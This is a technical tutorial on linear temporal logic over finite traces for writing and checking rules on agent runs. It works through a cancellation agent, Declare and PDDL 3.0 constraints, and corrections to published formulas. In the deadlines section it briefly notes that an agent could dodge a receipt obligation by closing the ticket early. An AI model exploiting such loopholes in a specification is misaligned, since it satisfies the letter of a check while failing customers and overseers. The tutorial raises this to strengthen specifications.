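# Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) as a language for stating what agents should and should not do

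## What does an LTLf formula say about an agent's behaviour?

Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) is a formal language for stating conditions on a finite sequence of steps. A formula can require that a fact hold at every step, that an event eventually happen, or that one condition stay true until another becomes true. A finished sequence either satisfies the formula or violates it. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, describe the formulas as statements of desired behaviour and list reinforcement learning, planning, robotics and business process management among the fields that use them. The sequence may consist of the states a system passes through, the actions an agent takes, or, often in practice, a mixture of both.

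### Origins

LTLf derives from a logic for programs that never stop. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) had operating systems in mind, "for which halting is rather an abnormal situation". The classical theory of program correctness compared a program's output with its input, which doesn't work for programs with no final output. Pnueli proposed to state correctness as a dependence between events over time, for example that whenever a request arrives, the system eventually grants it. He wrote such conditions with two operators, G for "henceforth always" and F for "it will be that", so this example becomes G(request → F grant). For systems with finitely many states, he assumed for simplicity that they never halt, and considered only infinite runs. Later researchers use a form of linear temporal logic (LTL) that adds the operators "next" and "until", which are not in the 1977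 paper.

Planning researchers adopted LTL to state goals about the whole course of a plan, where an ordinary goal describes only its final state. Researchers on business processes used variants of it to constrain the order of tasks. Plans and business processes end, so people in both fields were reading LTL formulas over finite sequences. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) pointed this out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, and added that the AI literature had hardly discussed how it changed the formulas' meaning. They named the finite reading LTLf, kept the syntax, and showed that some familiar formulas mean something quite different under it. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014), in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, traced how researchers had come to blur the finite and infinite readings. The constraints in PDDL 3.0, a standard language for planning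 problems, and in Declare, a system for modelling business processes, both drew on a catalogue of patterns developed for infinite runs.

### From a run to a trace

LTLf formulas apply to traces, which are finite, non-empty sequences of steps. Each step is the set of propositions, or yes-or-no facts, that are true at that point, and any proposition not in the set is false there. To turn an agent's run into a trace, someone has to choose the propositions and decide which of them hold at each step.

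Take a customer-service agent that handles cancellations, with eight propositions:

- v: the agent verifies the customer's identity
- k: the customer confirms
- c: the agent cancels the booking
- p: the agent charges the fee
- r: the agent sends a receipt
- w: the customer withdraws consent
- d: the agent deletes the customer's record
- t: the agent closes the ticket

Here are two runs of five steps each.

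| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good trace | {v} | {k} | {c} | {p} | {r, t} |
| Bad trace | {v} | {c} | {k} | {w} | {p} |

In the good trace, the agent checks who is calling, waits for the customer to confirm, cancels, charges the fee, and then sends the receipt and closes the ticket in a single step. In the bad trace, the agent cancels before the customer has confirmed. The customer confirms a step later but then withdraws consent, and the agent charges the fee anyway.

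Sets like {r, t} have to be derived from raw records such as a database, a chat log or a list of function calls. The procedure that decides from these records which propositions are true at each step is called the labelling, and papers differ in what information it uses. In *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning using Hidden Markov Models* (2022), it uses only the state of the environment. (That paper also distinguishes a trajectory, the raw sequence of states and actions, from a trace, the corresponding sequence of labels.) In *LTL2Action* (2021), a work on agents that follow temporal-logic instructions, the labelling uses the state and the agent's chosen action, and one can picture it as a collection of event detectors, each firing when its proposition holds. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), it also uses the state that follows the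 action. These differences matter for the cancellation agent. The current state of the database is enough to show that a booking is cancelled. Showing that it became cancelled at this step also requires the previous state, and showing that the agent cancelled it, rather than the airline, requires the action.

For language-model agents, the trace is usually built from a list of tool calls. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each step as the name of the tool, the arguments, the result and the position in the run. Its propositions are checkable properties of calls, such as that the agent called a search tool with a particular query. To show why these records are useful, the paper compares two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. In one run, the agent searches, reads a file and then answers. In the other, it gives the same answer from memory. If "the answer is correct"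 were the only proposition, and the labelling applied it only to the final answer, no formula could require the agent to look something up.

More generally, every formula gives the same verdict on two runs with the same trace. For the cancellation agent, p records that the agent charged a fee, and no formula over these eight propositions distinguishes a charge of 20 euros from one of 2,000. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* makes a version of this an explicit condition, requiring the labels to preserve enough of the history for the trace alone to determine the reward and whether the episode has ended. The same definition calls the labelling "perfect", meaning that it never mislabels. A real detector for k has to work out from a chat message whether the customer agreed. If it gets that wrong, the formula still returns a definite verdict, but on a trace that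 did not occur.

### States and actions

Almost every proposition in the cancellation example describes something that somebody does, but many rules concern the state of things, such as whether a booking is refundable. LTLf has no separate notion of action, so De Giacomo and colleagues represent both kinds of fact as propositions. They divide the propositions into fluents, which are facts about the situation that actions can change, and action names, and they add a formula requiring exactly one action per step. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, do much the same in different notation. Their model of two vehicles at a junction has a state proposition for "collision" and an atom do(i, a) for "agent i performs action a". To establish which agent was responsible for an outcome, they need one record of both the collision and the moves that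 led to it. Many real rules cover both results and conduct, so they need both state and action propositions.

Papers differ on which step of a trace should contain an action. In their encoding of planning problems, De Giacomo and Vardi put the action in the step that it produces, so its precondition has to hold one step earlier. Parker and colleagues put it in the step where the agent performs it, before its effects appear, so no action can be true at the final step. A formula that uses "next" correctly under one convention will therefore be off by one step under the other.

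The other concerns whether a proposition marks an event or a lasting condition. In the two traces above, v marks the event of verifying, so it is true at step 1 and false afterwards. It could instead mean "the customer's identity stands verified", and the good trace would then begin {v}, {v, k}, {v, c}. The choice affects the rule that the agent cancels only for verified customers, written as "at every step, if c then v". The good trace satisfies this rule if v is a lasting condition, but if v is an event, the trace violates it at step 3, where c is true and v is false, even though the agent did nothing wrong. Either labelling is fine, as long as whoever writes the formulas knows which one is in use.

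In Declare, propositions stand only for tasks, not for facts about states, and exactly one task happens at each step. The last step of the good trace, {r, t}, would therefore have to be split into two. LTLf itself allows a step to contain any number of propositions, including none.

### Grammar and truth conditions

Formulas grow out of propositions through five rules. If a is a proposition and φ and ψ are formulas, then the following are formulas too:

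a, ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ, X φ, φ U ψ

The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", X means "next" and U means "until". "Or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and the constants true and false are abbreviations from ordinary logic.

A formula has a truth value at each step of a trace. Number the steps from 1 to n (the papers mostly count from 0, which changes nothing). Then:

- a is true at step i if a belongs to the set at step i.
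- ¬φ is true at step i if φ is not true there.
- φ ∧ ψ is true at step i if both φ and ψ are true there.
- X φ is true at step i if i < n and φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at step i if there is a step j, with i ≤ j ≤ n, at which ψ is true, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j.

The trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at step 1, so the trace must be non-empty. For the same reason, the formula p on its own means "the agent charges the fee at the first step", not "at some point".

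For φ U ψ to be true at step i, the right-hand formula, ψ, must hold at step i or later, and φ must hold at every step from i until then. De Giacomo and Vardi's informal explanation of U reverses the two formulas, but their formal definition is the one given here, and the 2014 paper explains it correctly. If ψ is already true at step i, φ need not hold at all. It is also possible for φ to remain true after ψ becomes true, whereas "she waited until noon" suggests in English that she stopped waiting at noon.

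X φ requires a next step, so it is false at the last step of a trace whatever φ is. Fionda and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that must charge immediately after any step with a low battery. If the battery is low at the final step, the trace violates the rule because the robot has no later step in which to charge.

The remaining operators are abbreviations.

| Operator | Stands for | True at a step when |
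|---|---|---|
| F φ (eventually) | true U φ | φ holds now or at some later step |
| G φ (always) | ¬F¬φ | φ holds now and at every later step |
| φ W ψ (weak until) | (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ | φ holds until ψ arrives, or to the end of the trace if ψ never does |
| weak next φ | ¬X¬φ | φ holds at the next step, or there is no next step |
| last | ¬X true | this is the final step |

F and G both include the present step, a change Pnueli made when he adapted his system from an existing logic of tenses. The definition of last follows from the condition for X. Since "true" holds at every step, X true can fail only where there is no next step.

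U and W can give different results when the customer never confirms. Suppose the agent verifies the caller's identity, the caller decides to keep the booking, and the agent closes the ticket. The trace is {v}, {t}. The formula ¬c U k, "no cancellation until the customer confirms", is false on this trace because U requires k to occur, and it never does. The formula ¬c W k is true because c stays false to the end. Someone who wants to forbid unconfirmed cancellations almost certainly means W, since U also requires the customer to confirm, and the agent shouldn't be faulted if the customer doesn't.

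Notation varies between papers. De Giacomo and Vardi write a circle for X, a diamond for F and a box for G. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) uses a filled circle for weak next, which is true at the last step of a trace, where strong next is false. *LeanLTL* (2025) uses X with a superscript s for strong next and X with a superscript w for weak next. The notation most likely to cause mistakes is in *A Standard Grammar for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020), where a plain X means weak next and X[!] means strong next. Someone who copies a formula from a tool that follows this grammar and reads its X as strong next can get the wrong verdict on any trace where the X is evaluated at the last step.

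### Four formulas on the two traces

**F r** means that the agent sends a receipt at some step. It is short for true U r, which holds if r is true at some step j, because "true" holds at every earlier step. In the good trace, r is true at j = 5, so the formula is true. In the bad trace, none of the five sets contains r, so the formula is false.

**X k** means that the customer confirms at step 2, because evaluation starts at step 1 and X refers to the next step. The formula is true in the good trace, where step 2 is {k}, and false in the bad one, where step 2 is {c}. A bare X ties a condition to a fixed step, which is seldom what anyone wants. X is more useful inside a G. For example, G(c → X p) means that the fee immediately follows every cancellation. The good trace satisfies this formula, with c at step 3 and p at step 4. The bad trace violates it because c is at step 2 and step 3 contains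 only k.

**¬c U k** means that there is no cancellation until the customer confirms. In the good trace, k is true at step 2 and c is false at step 1, the only earlier step, so the formula is true. In the bad trace, k is true only at step 3, but c is already true at step 2, so the formula is false.

**G(p → F r)** means that every fee is followed by a receipt. Because the F is inside a G, we evaluate the formula from the inside out. We first find the truth value of F r at every step, then that of the implication p → F r, and then check whether the implication holds at all five steps.

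| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good trace: p | false | false | false | true | false |
| Good trace: F r | true | true | true | true | true |
| Good trace: p → F r | true | true | true | true | true |
| Bad trace: p | false | false | false | false | true |
| Bad trace: F r | false | false | false | false | false |
| Bad trace: p → F r | true | true | true | true | false |

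The good trace satisfies the formula. In the bad trace, the implication holds at the first four steps only because none of them has a fee. It fails at step 5, which has a fee but no receipt then or later, and one failure makes the G false. A receipt in the same step as the fee would have counted, because F includes the present.

The same goes for ¬c U k. If the second step of the bad trace were {c, k}, with the cancellation and the confirmation together, the formula would be true, because c has to be absent only before the step where k occurs. So if the labelling treats a whole turn of conversation as one step, an agent that cancels first and asks afterwards, within the same turn, satisfies the formula.

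### What a verdict amounts to

With eight propositions, there are 256 possible sets for a single step, and so about 1.1 trillion possible traces of five steps. A formula divides the traces of each length into those that satisfy it and those that do not, and this division is its whole content. There are no degrees of violation, so an agent that cancels one step too early violates ¬c U k just as much as an agent that never asks the customer at all.

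Fionda and colleagues define two ways to identify the parts of a trace that a verdict depends on. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts about particular steps that guarantees the verdict, whatever the rest of the trace contains. A minimal intervention is a minimal set of facts whose change would reverse the verdict. For ¬c U k on the bad trace, three facts together are sufficient for the violation: the agent cancels at step 2, and the customer confirms neither at step 1 nor at step 2. Changing any one of them would reverse the verdict. Nothing after step 2 affects this verdict, including the customer's late confirmation and the fee that the agent charges after the customer has withdrawn consent. Catching that fee requires another formula, such as G(w → G¬p).

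## How are start conditions, end conditions, prohibitions and changing constraints written?

Rules for an agent take a few forms: what must happen first or last, what must never happen, what must come before or after something else, and what changes once some event has occurred. The table gives a formula for each form, using the cancellation example, with one trace that satisfies it and one that violates it. Each trace is short and tests only one rule, so most of them break other rules in the table.

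| Requirement | Formula | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run starts with an identity check | v | {v}, {t} | {k}, {v}, {t} |
| The run ends with the agent closing the ticket | F(last ∧ t) | {v}, {t} | {v}, {t}, {r} |
| The agent never deletes the record | G ¬d | {v}, {t} | {v}, {d}, {t} |
| No cancellation until the customer confirms | ¬c W k | {v}, {k}, {c} | {v}, {c}, {k} |
| A receipt follows every fee | G(p → F r) | {p}, {v}, {r} | {r}, {p}, {t} |
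| Once the customer withdraws consent, no fee ever again | G(w → G ¬p) | {p}, {w}, {t} | {w}, {k}, {p} |
| Once the customer withdraws consent, no fee until they confirm again | G(w → (¬p W k)) | {w}, {k}, {p} | {k}, {w}, {p} |
| A receipt within two steps of every fee | G(p → (r ∨ X(r ∨ X r))) | {p}, {v}, {r} | {p}, {v}, {k}, {r} |
| At most one fee | ¬F(p ∧ X F p) | {v}, {p}, {t} | {p}, {v}, {p} |
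| Exactly one fee | F p ∧ ¬F(p ∧ X F p) | {v}, {p}, {t} | {v}, {t} |

### The first and the last step

The start condition v needs no temporal operator, because evaluation begins at step 1. It doesn't restrict what else happens at that step, so an agent that verifies and cancels in a single step, {v, c}, satisfies it. The result also depends on where the log begins. If the first entry in every log is the customer's greeting, every run violates v, whatever the agent does afterwards. In that case the intended rule is probably about order, with verification coming before any consequential action, which is written (¬c ∧ ¬p) W v.

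For the end condition, the F is there to reach the final step. Without it, last ∧ t applies to step 1, and only a trace one step long can satisfy it. De Giacomo and colleagues make this slip in their list of planning constraints, where "at end φ" appears as last ∧ φ. Two other formulas are equivalent to F(last ∧ t) on finite traces. One is G(last → t). The other is G F t, which Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues (2025), in *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells*, use as their "end" template. G F t requires a t now or later from every step, and at the final step only "now" is left. (On infinite traces G F t means something else.)

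F(last ∧ t) also accepts a run in which the agent closes the ticket, carries on working and closes it again. Adding G(t → last) makes closing final, because this formula is false if any step follows a step where t holds. The rule needs both formulas, since G(t → last) alone would accept a run in which the agent never closes the ticket.

In the planning language PDDL 3.0, a bare goal condition applies to the final state. Gerevini and Long (2005), who defined the language's constraints in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, chose this reading to preserve the meaning of existing goals. They point out that LTL would evaluate the condition at the current state. So a bare "the ticket is closed" is an end condition in a PDDL goal and a start condition in LTLf.

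### Prohibitions and order

G ¬d prohibits a deletion at every step, including the first and the last, and ¬F d is equivalent. Moving the negation outside G changes the meaning, because ¬G d is true if at least one step has no deletion. Without G, ¬d rules out a deletion only at step 1.

The order rule ¬c W k is a prohibition with an end point. Like ¬c U k, it permits a cancellation in the same step as the confirmation. If the confirmation must come strictly earlier, the formula is ¬c W (k ∧ ¬c), which keeps the prohibition in force until a step contains a confirmation and no cancellation. It rejects {v}, {c, k} and still accepts {k}, {c}. If an agent's labelling merges a whole turn of conversation into one step, the strict version is usually safer, though it also rejects an agent that asked first and then cancelled within the same turn.

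*Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) uses a factory rule with the same form, under which nobody may package a product until inspection is complete.

### Obligations

The formula G(p → F r), where p marks a fee and r a receipt, can be satisfied by a receipt in the same step as the fee. G(p → X F r) requires the receipt to come in a later step, so no run may end on a fee.

The formula allows one receipt to cover several fees. In the trace {p}, {p}, {r}, the single receipt is enough for both charges because r lies in the future of both steps. If the agent must send a receipt before it charges again, the rule is G(p → X(¬p U r)). From the step after each fee, the agent may not charge a new fee until it sends a receipt, and it must eventually send one. The rule needs U because, with W, an agent that charged once and then neither charged again nor sent a receipt would satisfy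 it.

### Constraints that change during the run

Suppose an agent may charge a fee until the customer withdraws consent, but not from then on. The formula G(w → G ¬p) expresses this. The outer G makes the rule apply to a withdrawal at any step, and the inner G forbids fees from that step to the end of the trace. Earlier fees are unaffected, and later events can't lift the ban. Leaving out the outer G gives w → G ¬p, which only applies if the withdrawal occurs at step 1. The bad trace satisfies that formula, although the agent in it charges the fee one step after the withdrawal.

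The ban includes the step of the withdrawal, so {w, p} is a violation. This may penalise an agent unfairly if it charged the fee just before the customer changed their mind and the labelling puts both events in one step. The formula G(w → ¬X F p) starts the ban one step later and accepts {w, p}. It also handles a withdrawal at the last step correctly, because X F p is false there and ¬X F p is therefore true.

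Many permissions can be renewed, and for those the inner part becomes ¬p W k, which means that no fee may be charged until the customer confirms again. The following run satisfies one of the two rules and violates the other.

{v}, {k}, {w}, {k}, {c}, {p}, {r, t}

The customer confirms, withdraws and confirms again before the agent cancels and charges the fee. The permanent switch fails at step 3, because w is true there and a fee follows at step 6. The renewable version bans fees only from step 3 until the next k, at step 4, so it allows the fee at step 6. Both versions hold trivially at every other step, because w is false there. If the customer withdrew again at step 5, the outer G would make the ban apply again from that step, and the fee at step 6 would violate the renewable version too.

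W is the right operator here for the same reason as in ¬c W k. With U, the formula G(w → (¬p U k)) would be false for every run in which the customer permanently withdraws consent, even if the agent never charges anything.

The ban lifts at the step where confirmation is renewed, so {w}, {k, p} is acceptable. A problem arises when withdrawal and confirmation fall in the same step. In {w, k}, {p}, the k satisfies ¬p W k at once, so p is never banned. If the customer said "yes, go ahead" and then "no, wait" in a single message, the trace doesn't show which came last. A cautious version counts only confirmations from later steps: G(w → (¬p ∧ weak next (¬p W k))). This rejects {w, k}, {p}, and the weak next keeps the formula from failing just because the withdrawal is in the last step.

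Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* treats such rules more generally. It is the online form of the catalogue for infinite runs that both Declare and PDDL 3.0 drew on, and it separates what a rule requires from its scope, the stretch of the run in which the rule applies. Here are the five scopes for "no fee", with verdicts on two traces from the table above.

| Scope | Formula | {w}, {k}, {p} | {k}, {w}, {p} |
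|---|---|---|---|
| Globally | G ¬p | violated | violated |
| Before k | F k → (¬p U k) | satisfied | satisfied |
| After w | G(w → G ¬p) | violated | violated |
| Between w and k | G((w ∧ ¬k ∧ F k) → (¬p U k)) | satisfied | satisfied |
| After w until k | G((w ∧ ¬k) → (¬p W k)) | satisfied | violated |

The last row is the renewable ban. Its extra ¬k changes nothing, because ¬p W k is already true wherever k is true. The row above it, "between w and k", looks almost the same in English but applies only if a k eventually arrives. No k follows the w in the trace {k}, {w}, {p}, so that row allows an agent to charge a customer who has left for good. "Before k" has the same limitation, so F k → (¬c U k), as a rule about cancellations, would allow an agent to cancel for a customer who never confirms.

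Permissions can change too. Under ¬c W k, a single confirmation licenses every later cancellation, including one after a withdrawal. Where each cancellation needs its own confirmation, the ban has to come back after every use:

(¬c W k) ∧ G(c → weak next (¬c W k))

The first part covers the first cancellation, and the second part reimposes the ban from the step after each cancellation. So {k}, {c}, {k}, {c} satisfies the formula and {k}, {c}, {c} violates it. In Declare this pattern is "alternate precedence", but the version in De Giacomo and colleagues' table uses X where it should use weak next. With X, no run that ends on a cancellation could satisfy the formula, so even {k}, {c} would fail.

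Barbaro and colleagues avoid the problem by looking backwards. They add two past operators to LTLf. Y ("yesterday") is true if there was a previous step and the condition held there, and S ("since") is the mirror image of until. Their formula, G(c → Y(¬c S k)), requires each cancellation to have a confirmation at an earlier step, with no cancellation in between. The end of the trace doesn't affect this check. The two versions differ only when a confirmation and a cancellation share a step. In the weak-next version, that confirmation counts towards the cancellation in the same step, while in the backward-looking version it counts towards the next cancellation. So the one-step trace {k, c} satisfies only the weak-next version, and the trace {k}, {k, c}, {c} satisfies only the backward-looking one.

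A prohibition can also turn into an obligation. A company might forbid the agent to delete records but require deletion once the customer has withdrawn consent. If these rules are written as G ¬d and G(w → F d), no trace that contains a withdrawal can satisfy both. The company probably means (¬d W w) ∧ G(w → F d), which forbids deletion until consent is withdrawn and then requires it at some point. The trace {v}, {w}, {d} satisfies this formula, while {v}, {d} and {v}, {w} violate it.

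All these formulas need temporal operators to keep track of past events, because w and k are true only at the steps where those events happen. If the labelling instead supplied a proposition that was true at every step where consent stands withdrawn, the renewable ban would simplify to "at every step, if consent stands withdrawn, no fee". The code that produces the labels would then have to track withdrawals and renewals.

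### Deadlines and counts

A deadline is written as a chain of X's. In G(p → (r ∨ X(r ∨ X r))), the receipt (r) may come in the same step as the fee (p), one step later or two steps later. Each X requires a next step to exist, so {p}, {t} violates the rule even though the run ended after only one of the two permitted steps. If weak next replaces X, that run satisfies the rule, while {p}, {v}, {k}, {r} still violates it because the receipt comes three steps after the fee. The weak version seems fair if the customer hung up, but if the agent decides when to close the ticket, it can avoid sending the receipt by closing the ticket early.

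Minimum waits are written the same way, but with X negated. The rule that the agent may not charge within two steps after a cancellation is G(c → (¬X p ∧ ¬X X p)). The good trace would violate it, because the fee comes directly after the cancellation. The rule doesn't need weak next, because ¬X p is true when there is no next step.

Steps are only a rough measure of time. If every tool call is a step, two steps could take milliseconds, or a day if the agent is waiting for the customer. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) attaches intervals of clock time to the operators, so a constraint can require B to occur at least a and less than b time units after A. This requires timestamps in the trace and an extension of the logic.

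F includes the present step, which again matters for counting. "At most one fee" means that no fee has another fee strictly after it, written ¬F(p ∧ X F p). Barbaro and colleagues write the equivalent G(p → ¬X F p). The 2014 table omits the X and has ¬F(a ∧ F a). Any step with an a also satisfies F a, so that formula reduces to ¬F a and forbids the event entirely. "Exactly once" adds F p to the correct version. Higher limits need more nesting, so "at most two fees" is ¬F(p ∧ X F(p ∧ X F p)).

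These formulas count the steps at which p is true, so they suit events but not lasting conditions. If v meant "the customer's identity is currently verified", a single verification would make v true at several steps in a row, and "at most once" would wrongly reject the run. The formula G(v → (v W G ¬v)) instead allows at most one unbroken stretch of v. It requires that whenever v is true, it stays true until it becomes false for good or the trace ends.

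### The Declare patterns

Most of the formulas so far have names in Declare, whose patterns fall into four families. Existence patterns concern how often a task occurs, and choice patterns concern which of two tasks occurs. Relation patterns require one task if another occurs, and negation patterns forbid it. The table lists the 18 patterns in De Giacomo and colleagues' paper, with the formulas corrected where necessary.

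| Family | Pattern | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | existence | F a |
| | absence 2 (at most once) | ¬F(a ∧ X F a) * |
| Choice | choice | F a ∨ F b |
| | exclusive choice | (F a ∨ F b) ∧ ¬(F a ∧ F b) |
| Relation | responded existence | F a → F b |
| | coexistence | (F a → F b) ∧ (F b → F a) |
| | response | G(a → F b) |
| | precedence | ¬b W a |
| | succession | response and precedence together |
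| | alternate response | G(a → X(¬a U b)) |
| | alternate precedence | (¬b W a) ∧ G(b → weak next (¬b W a)) * |
| | alternate succession | alternate response and alternate precedence together * |
| | chain response | G(a → X b) |
| | chain precedence | ¬b ∧ G(X b → a) * |
| | chain succession | chain response and chain precedence together * |
| Negation | not coexistence | ¬(F a ∧ F b) |
| | negation succession | G(a → ¬F b) |
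| | negation chain succession | G(a → ¬X b) * |

An asterisk marks the six formulas that differ from the 2014 paper. The errors in "at most once" and alternate precedence are described above, and alternate succession inherits the alternate precedence error. Chain precedence should mean that b occurs only immediately after a. The paper has G(X b → a), which checks every b from the second step on but lets a run begin with b. The extra ¬b prevents this, and chain succession needs it too. The formula in Andreoni and colleagues' 2026 table has the same error, although the description beside it says that a immediately precedes every b. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* avoids the problem with a past operator. Its formula is essentially G(b → Y a), and Y a is false at the first step.

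The formula for negation chain succession, the rule that b must not come directly after a, had a different error. De Giacomo and colleagues wrote G(a ≡ X ¬b), where ≡ means "exactly when". They noticed that this also bars a from the last step and proposed G(a ≡ ¬X b). But the equivalence is still wrong because it requires b to come directly after every step without a, so a run in which neither task occurs violates the formula. Andreoni and colleagues use an implication, G(a → ¬X b), which gives the intended meaning.

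*Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) groups choice, responded existence and coexistence as non-temporal patterns, because they depend only on which tasks occur in the trace, not on their order. For a fee (p) and a receipt (r), responded existence is written F p → F r. The trace {r}, {p}, where the receipt comes first, satisfies this constraint but violates response, because no receipt follows the fee.

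The permanent switch is the same constraint as negation succession, since ¬F p and G ¬p are equivalent. The renewable ban is not among the 18 entries and has to be written by hand or taken from the older catalogue. Sources also give the same formula different names. Andreoni and colleagues call G(A → X B) chain succession, but it is chain response in the 2014 table, so it is worth checking the formula behind a name before relying on it.

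Exactly one task happens at each step in Declare, so most questions about boundary steps don't arise. For example, a cancellation and a confirmation can't share a step, so it makes no difference whether precedence would allow them to. But if the patterns are used for an agent and several propositions can be true at the same step, whoever writes the constraints has to answer those questions.

Barbaro and colleagues prove that three templates (at most once, end and alternate precedence) can reproduce exactly the runs of any safe and sound Workflow net, a flowchart-like process model that can always run to completion and in which every step can be taken in some run. To handle branches, they let a set of tasks replace a single task in a template. For example, the constraint "every b needs an a or a w since the previous b" accepts the run a, b, c, f, u, w, b, because an a precedes the first b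 and a w comes between the two b's.

### The PDDL 3.0 constraints

Declare describes tasks. PDDL 3.0 describes the states that a plan passes through. Gerevini and Long saw value in constraints on actions but left them out of this version of the language. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* later took up that side, with rules such as that a truck must refuel before it drives, and *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* treats them as constraints on the sequence of actions. PDDL 3.0 also doesn't allow its temporal operators to be nested freely. It offers a fixed list, where φ and ψ are conditions on a single state:

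| Constraint | Formula in LTLf |
|---|---|
| at end φ | F(last ∧ φ) * |
| always φ | G φ |
| sometime φ | F φ |
| within n φ | φ ∨ X φ ∨ X X φ ∨ …, up to n X's |
| at-most-once φ | G(φ → (φ W G ¬φ)) * |
| sometime-after φ ψ | G(φ → F ψ) |
| sometime-before φ ψ | ¬φ W (ψ ∧ ¬φ) |
| always-within n φ ψ | G(φ → (ψ ∨ X ψ ∨ …)), up to n X's |
| hold-during m n φ | φ at every step from m to n − 1, counting from 0, as far as the trace goes * |
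| hold-after n φ | readings differ |

Asterisks again mark corrections to the 2014 paper. At-most-once allows a condition to hold for one unbroken stretch, which suits states. Gerevini and Long give the example of wanting no truck to visit any destination more than once. A truck that spends four steps unloading has still made only one visit. De Giacomo and colleagues translate the constraint as G(φ → (φ W ¬φ)), but every trace satisfies this formula, because any condition holds until it stops holding or holds to the end. Gerevini and Long's own equivalence correctly uses "always not φ" as the end point, but it uses the strong until. It therefore rejects a plan in which φ becomes true once and stays true to the end, even though their definition allows it.

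*Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) uses step numbers to show that sometime-after allows ψ to hold in the same state as φ, while sometime-before requires ψ to hold in a strictly earlier state. The argument order is easy to get wrong, because in "sometime-before φ ψ" the condition that has to come first is ψ. The rule that a confirmation (k) precedes any cancellation (c) is written "sometime-before c k", while in Declare it is precedence with k as the first argument.

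Mantenoglou and colleagues translate five of the constraints into ordinary planning problems, and the planner has to remember little for each. "Always" takes no memory, since the planner avoids any action that would make φ false. At-most-once takes a single marker, which records that φ has been true before. For sometime-after, the marker turns off when φ holds without ψ, turns back on when ψ holds, and must be on when the plan ends. One marker is enough however many times φ has occurred, because a single later ψ satisfies the requirement for all of them.

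Numerical bounds in PDDL count "happenings" when the plan has no clock. A happening is a point at which one or more actions take effect, so "within 10" can cover ten actions in a sequential plan and many more in a parallel one. Hold-during excludes the end of its interval, so "hold-during 2 4" covers times 2 and 3. The 2014 formula treats the second number as a length and covers times 2 to 6. It also requires the plan to last that long, which Gerevini and Long's version doesn't.

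Hold-after has three readings. Gerevini and Long say that φ must be true after the given time. They encode this with a dummy proposition that is true from that time on, and require that whenever the dummy is true, φ is true then or later. The dummy is still true in the final state, so for any plan that lasts that long, the encoding in effect requires φ at the end. De Giacomo and colleagues require φ at some step after the given time. Planning.wiki, an online guide to the language, explains "hold-after 40 (empty lorry1)" as meaning that the lorry is empty after time 40 and remains so. If the lorry is empty at time 50, and then someone loads it and leaves it loaded, only De Giacomo and colleagues' formula is satisfied. Anyone who needs this constraint would do better to write the intended LTLf formula.

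### Six rules on the two example traces

The good trace from the cancellation example is {v}, {k}, {c}, {p}, {r, t}, and the bad trace is {v}, {c}, {k}, {w}, {p}.

| Formula | Good trace | Bad trace |
|---|---|---|
| v | satisfied: v at step 1 | satisfied: v at step 1 |
| F(last ∧ t) | satisfied: t at step 5, the last | violated: step 5 is {p} |
| G ¬d | satisfied: no d anywhere | satisfied: no d anywhere |
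| ¬c W k | satisfied: k at step 2, c at step 3 | violated: c at step 2, k at step 3 |
| G(p → F r) | satisfied: p at step 4, r at step 5 | violated: p at step 5, no r |
| G(w → G ¬p) | satisfied: no w anywhere | violated: w at step 4, p at step 5 |

The good trace satisfies all six. It satisfies the last one vacuously, because the customer never withdraws consent. The bad trace satisfies only the start condition and the prohibition on deleting records. It would also violate the renewable ban, G(w → (¬p W k)), if that replaced the permanent switch, because its only confirmation comes at step 3, before the withdrawal.

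## What changes when traces end instead of running forever?

Most of the rules for the cancellation agent mean the same thing whether or not the run ends. G ¬d forbids a deletion at every step, whether there are five steps or infinitely many. G(p → F r) requires a receipt at or after every fee under both readings. The truth conditions of LTL are those of LTLf without the references to a final step n, so a formula changes its meaning only if it matters that there is a last step. It does matter for some very common formulas, including G F φ, F G φ and almost any formula containing X.

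### Nested G and F

On an infinite trace, G F φ means that φ holds infinitely often, so at every step another φ is still to come. F G φ means that φ holds permanently from some step on. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop et al., 2026) uses the standard names, recurrence for the first property and persistence for the second. A server that alternates forever between busy and idle satisfies G F busy but not F G busy, because it never stays busy.

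On a finite trace, both formulas mean "φ holds at the last step".

- If G F φ is true, then F φ is true at every step, including n. No step follows n, so φ itself must hold at n. Conversely, if φ holds at n, then F φ is true at every step, because n is never in the past.
- If F G φ is true, then there is a step j such that φ holds at every step from j to n, and so it holds at n. Conversely, if φ holds at n, we can choose j = n.

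This is why G F t could express "the run ends with the agent closing the ticket". De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that directly nesting G and F is never meaningful in LTLf. Nesting them with something in between is fine. In G(p → F r), the F applies only at steps with a fee, so the formula doesn't reduce to a condition on the last step.

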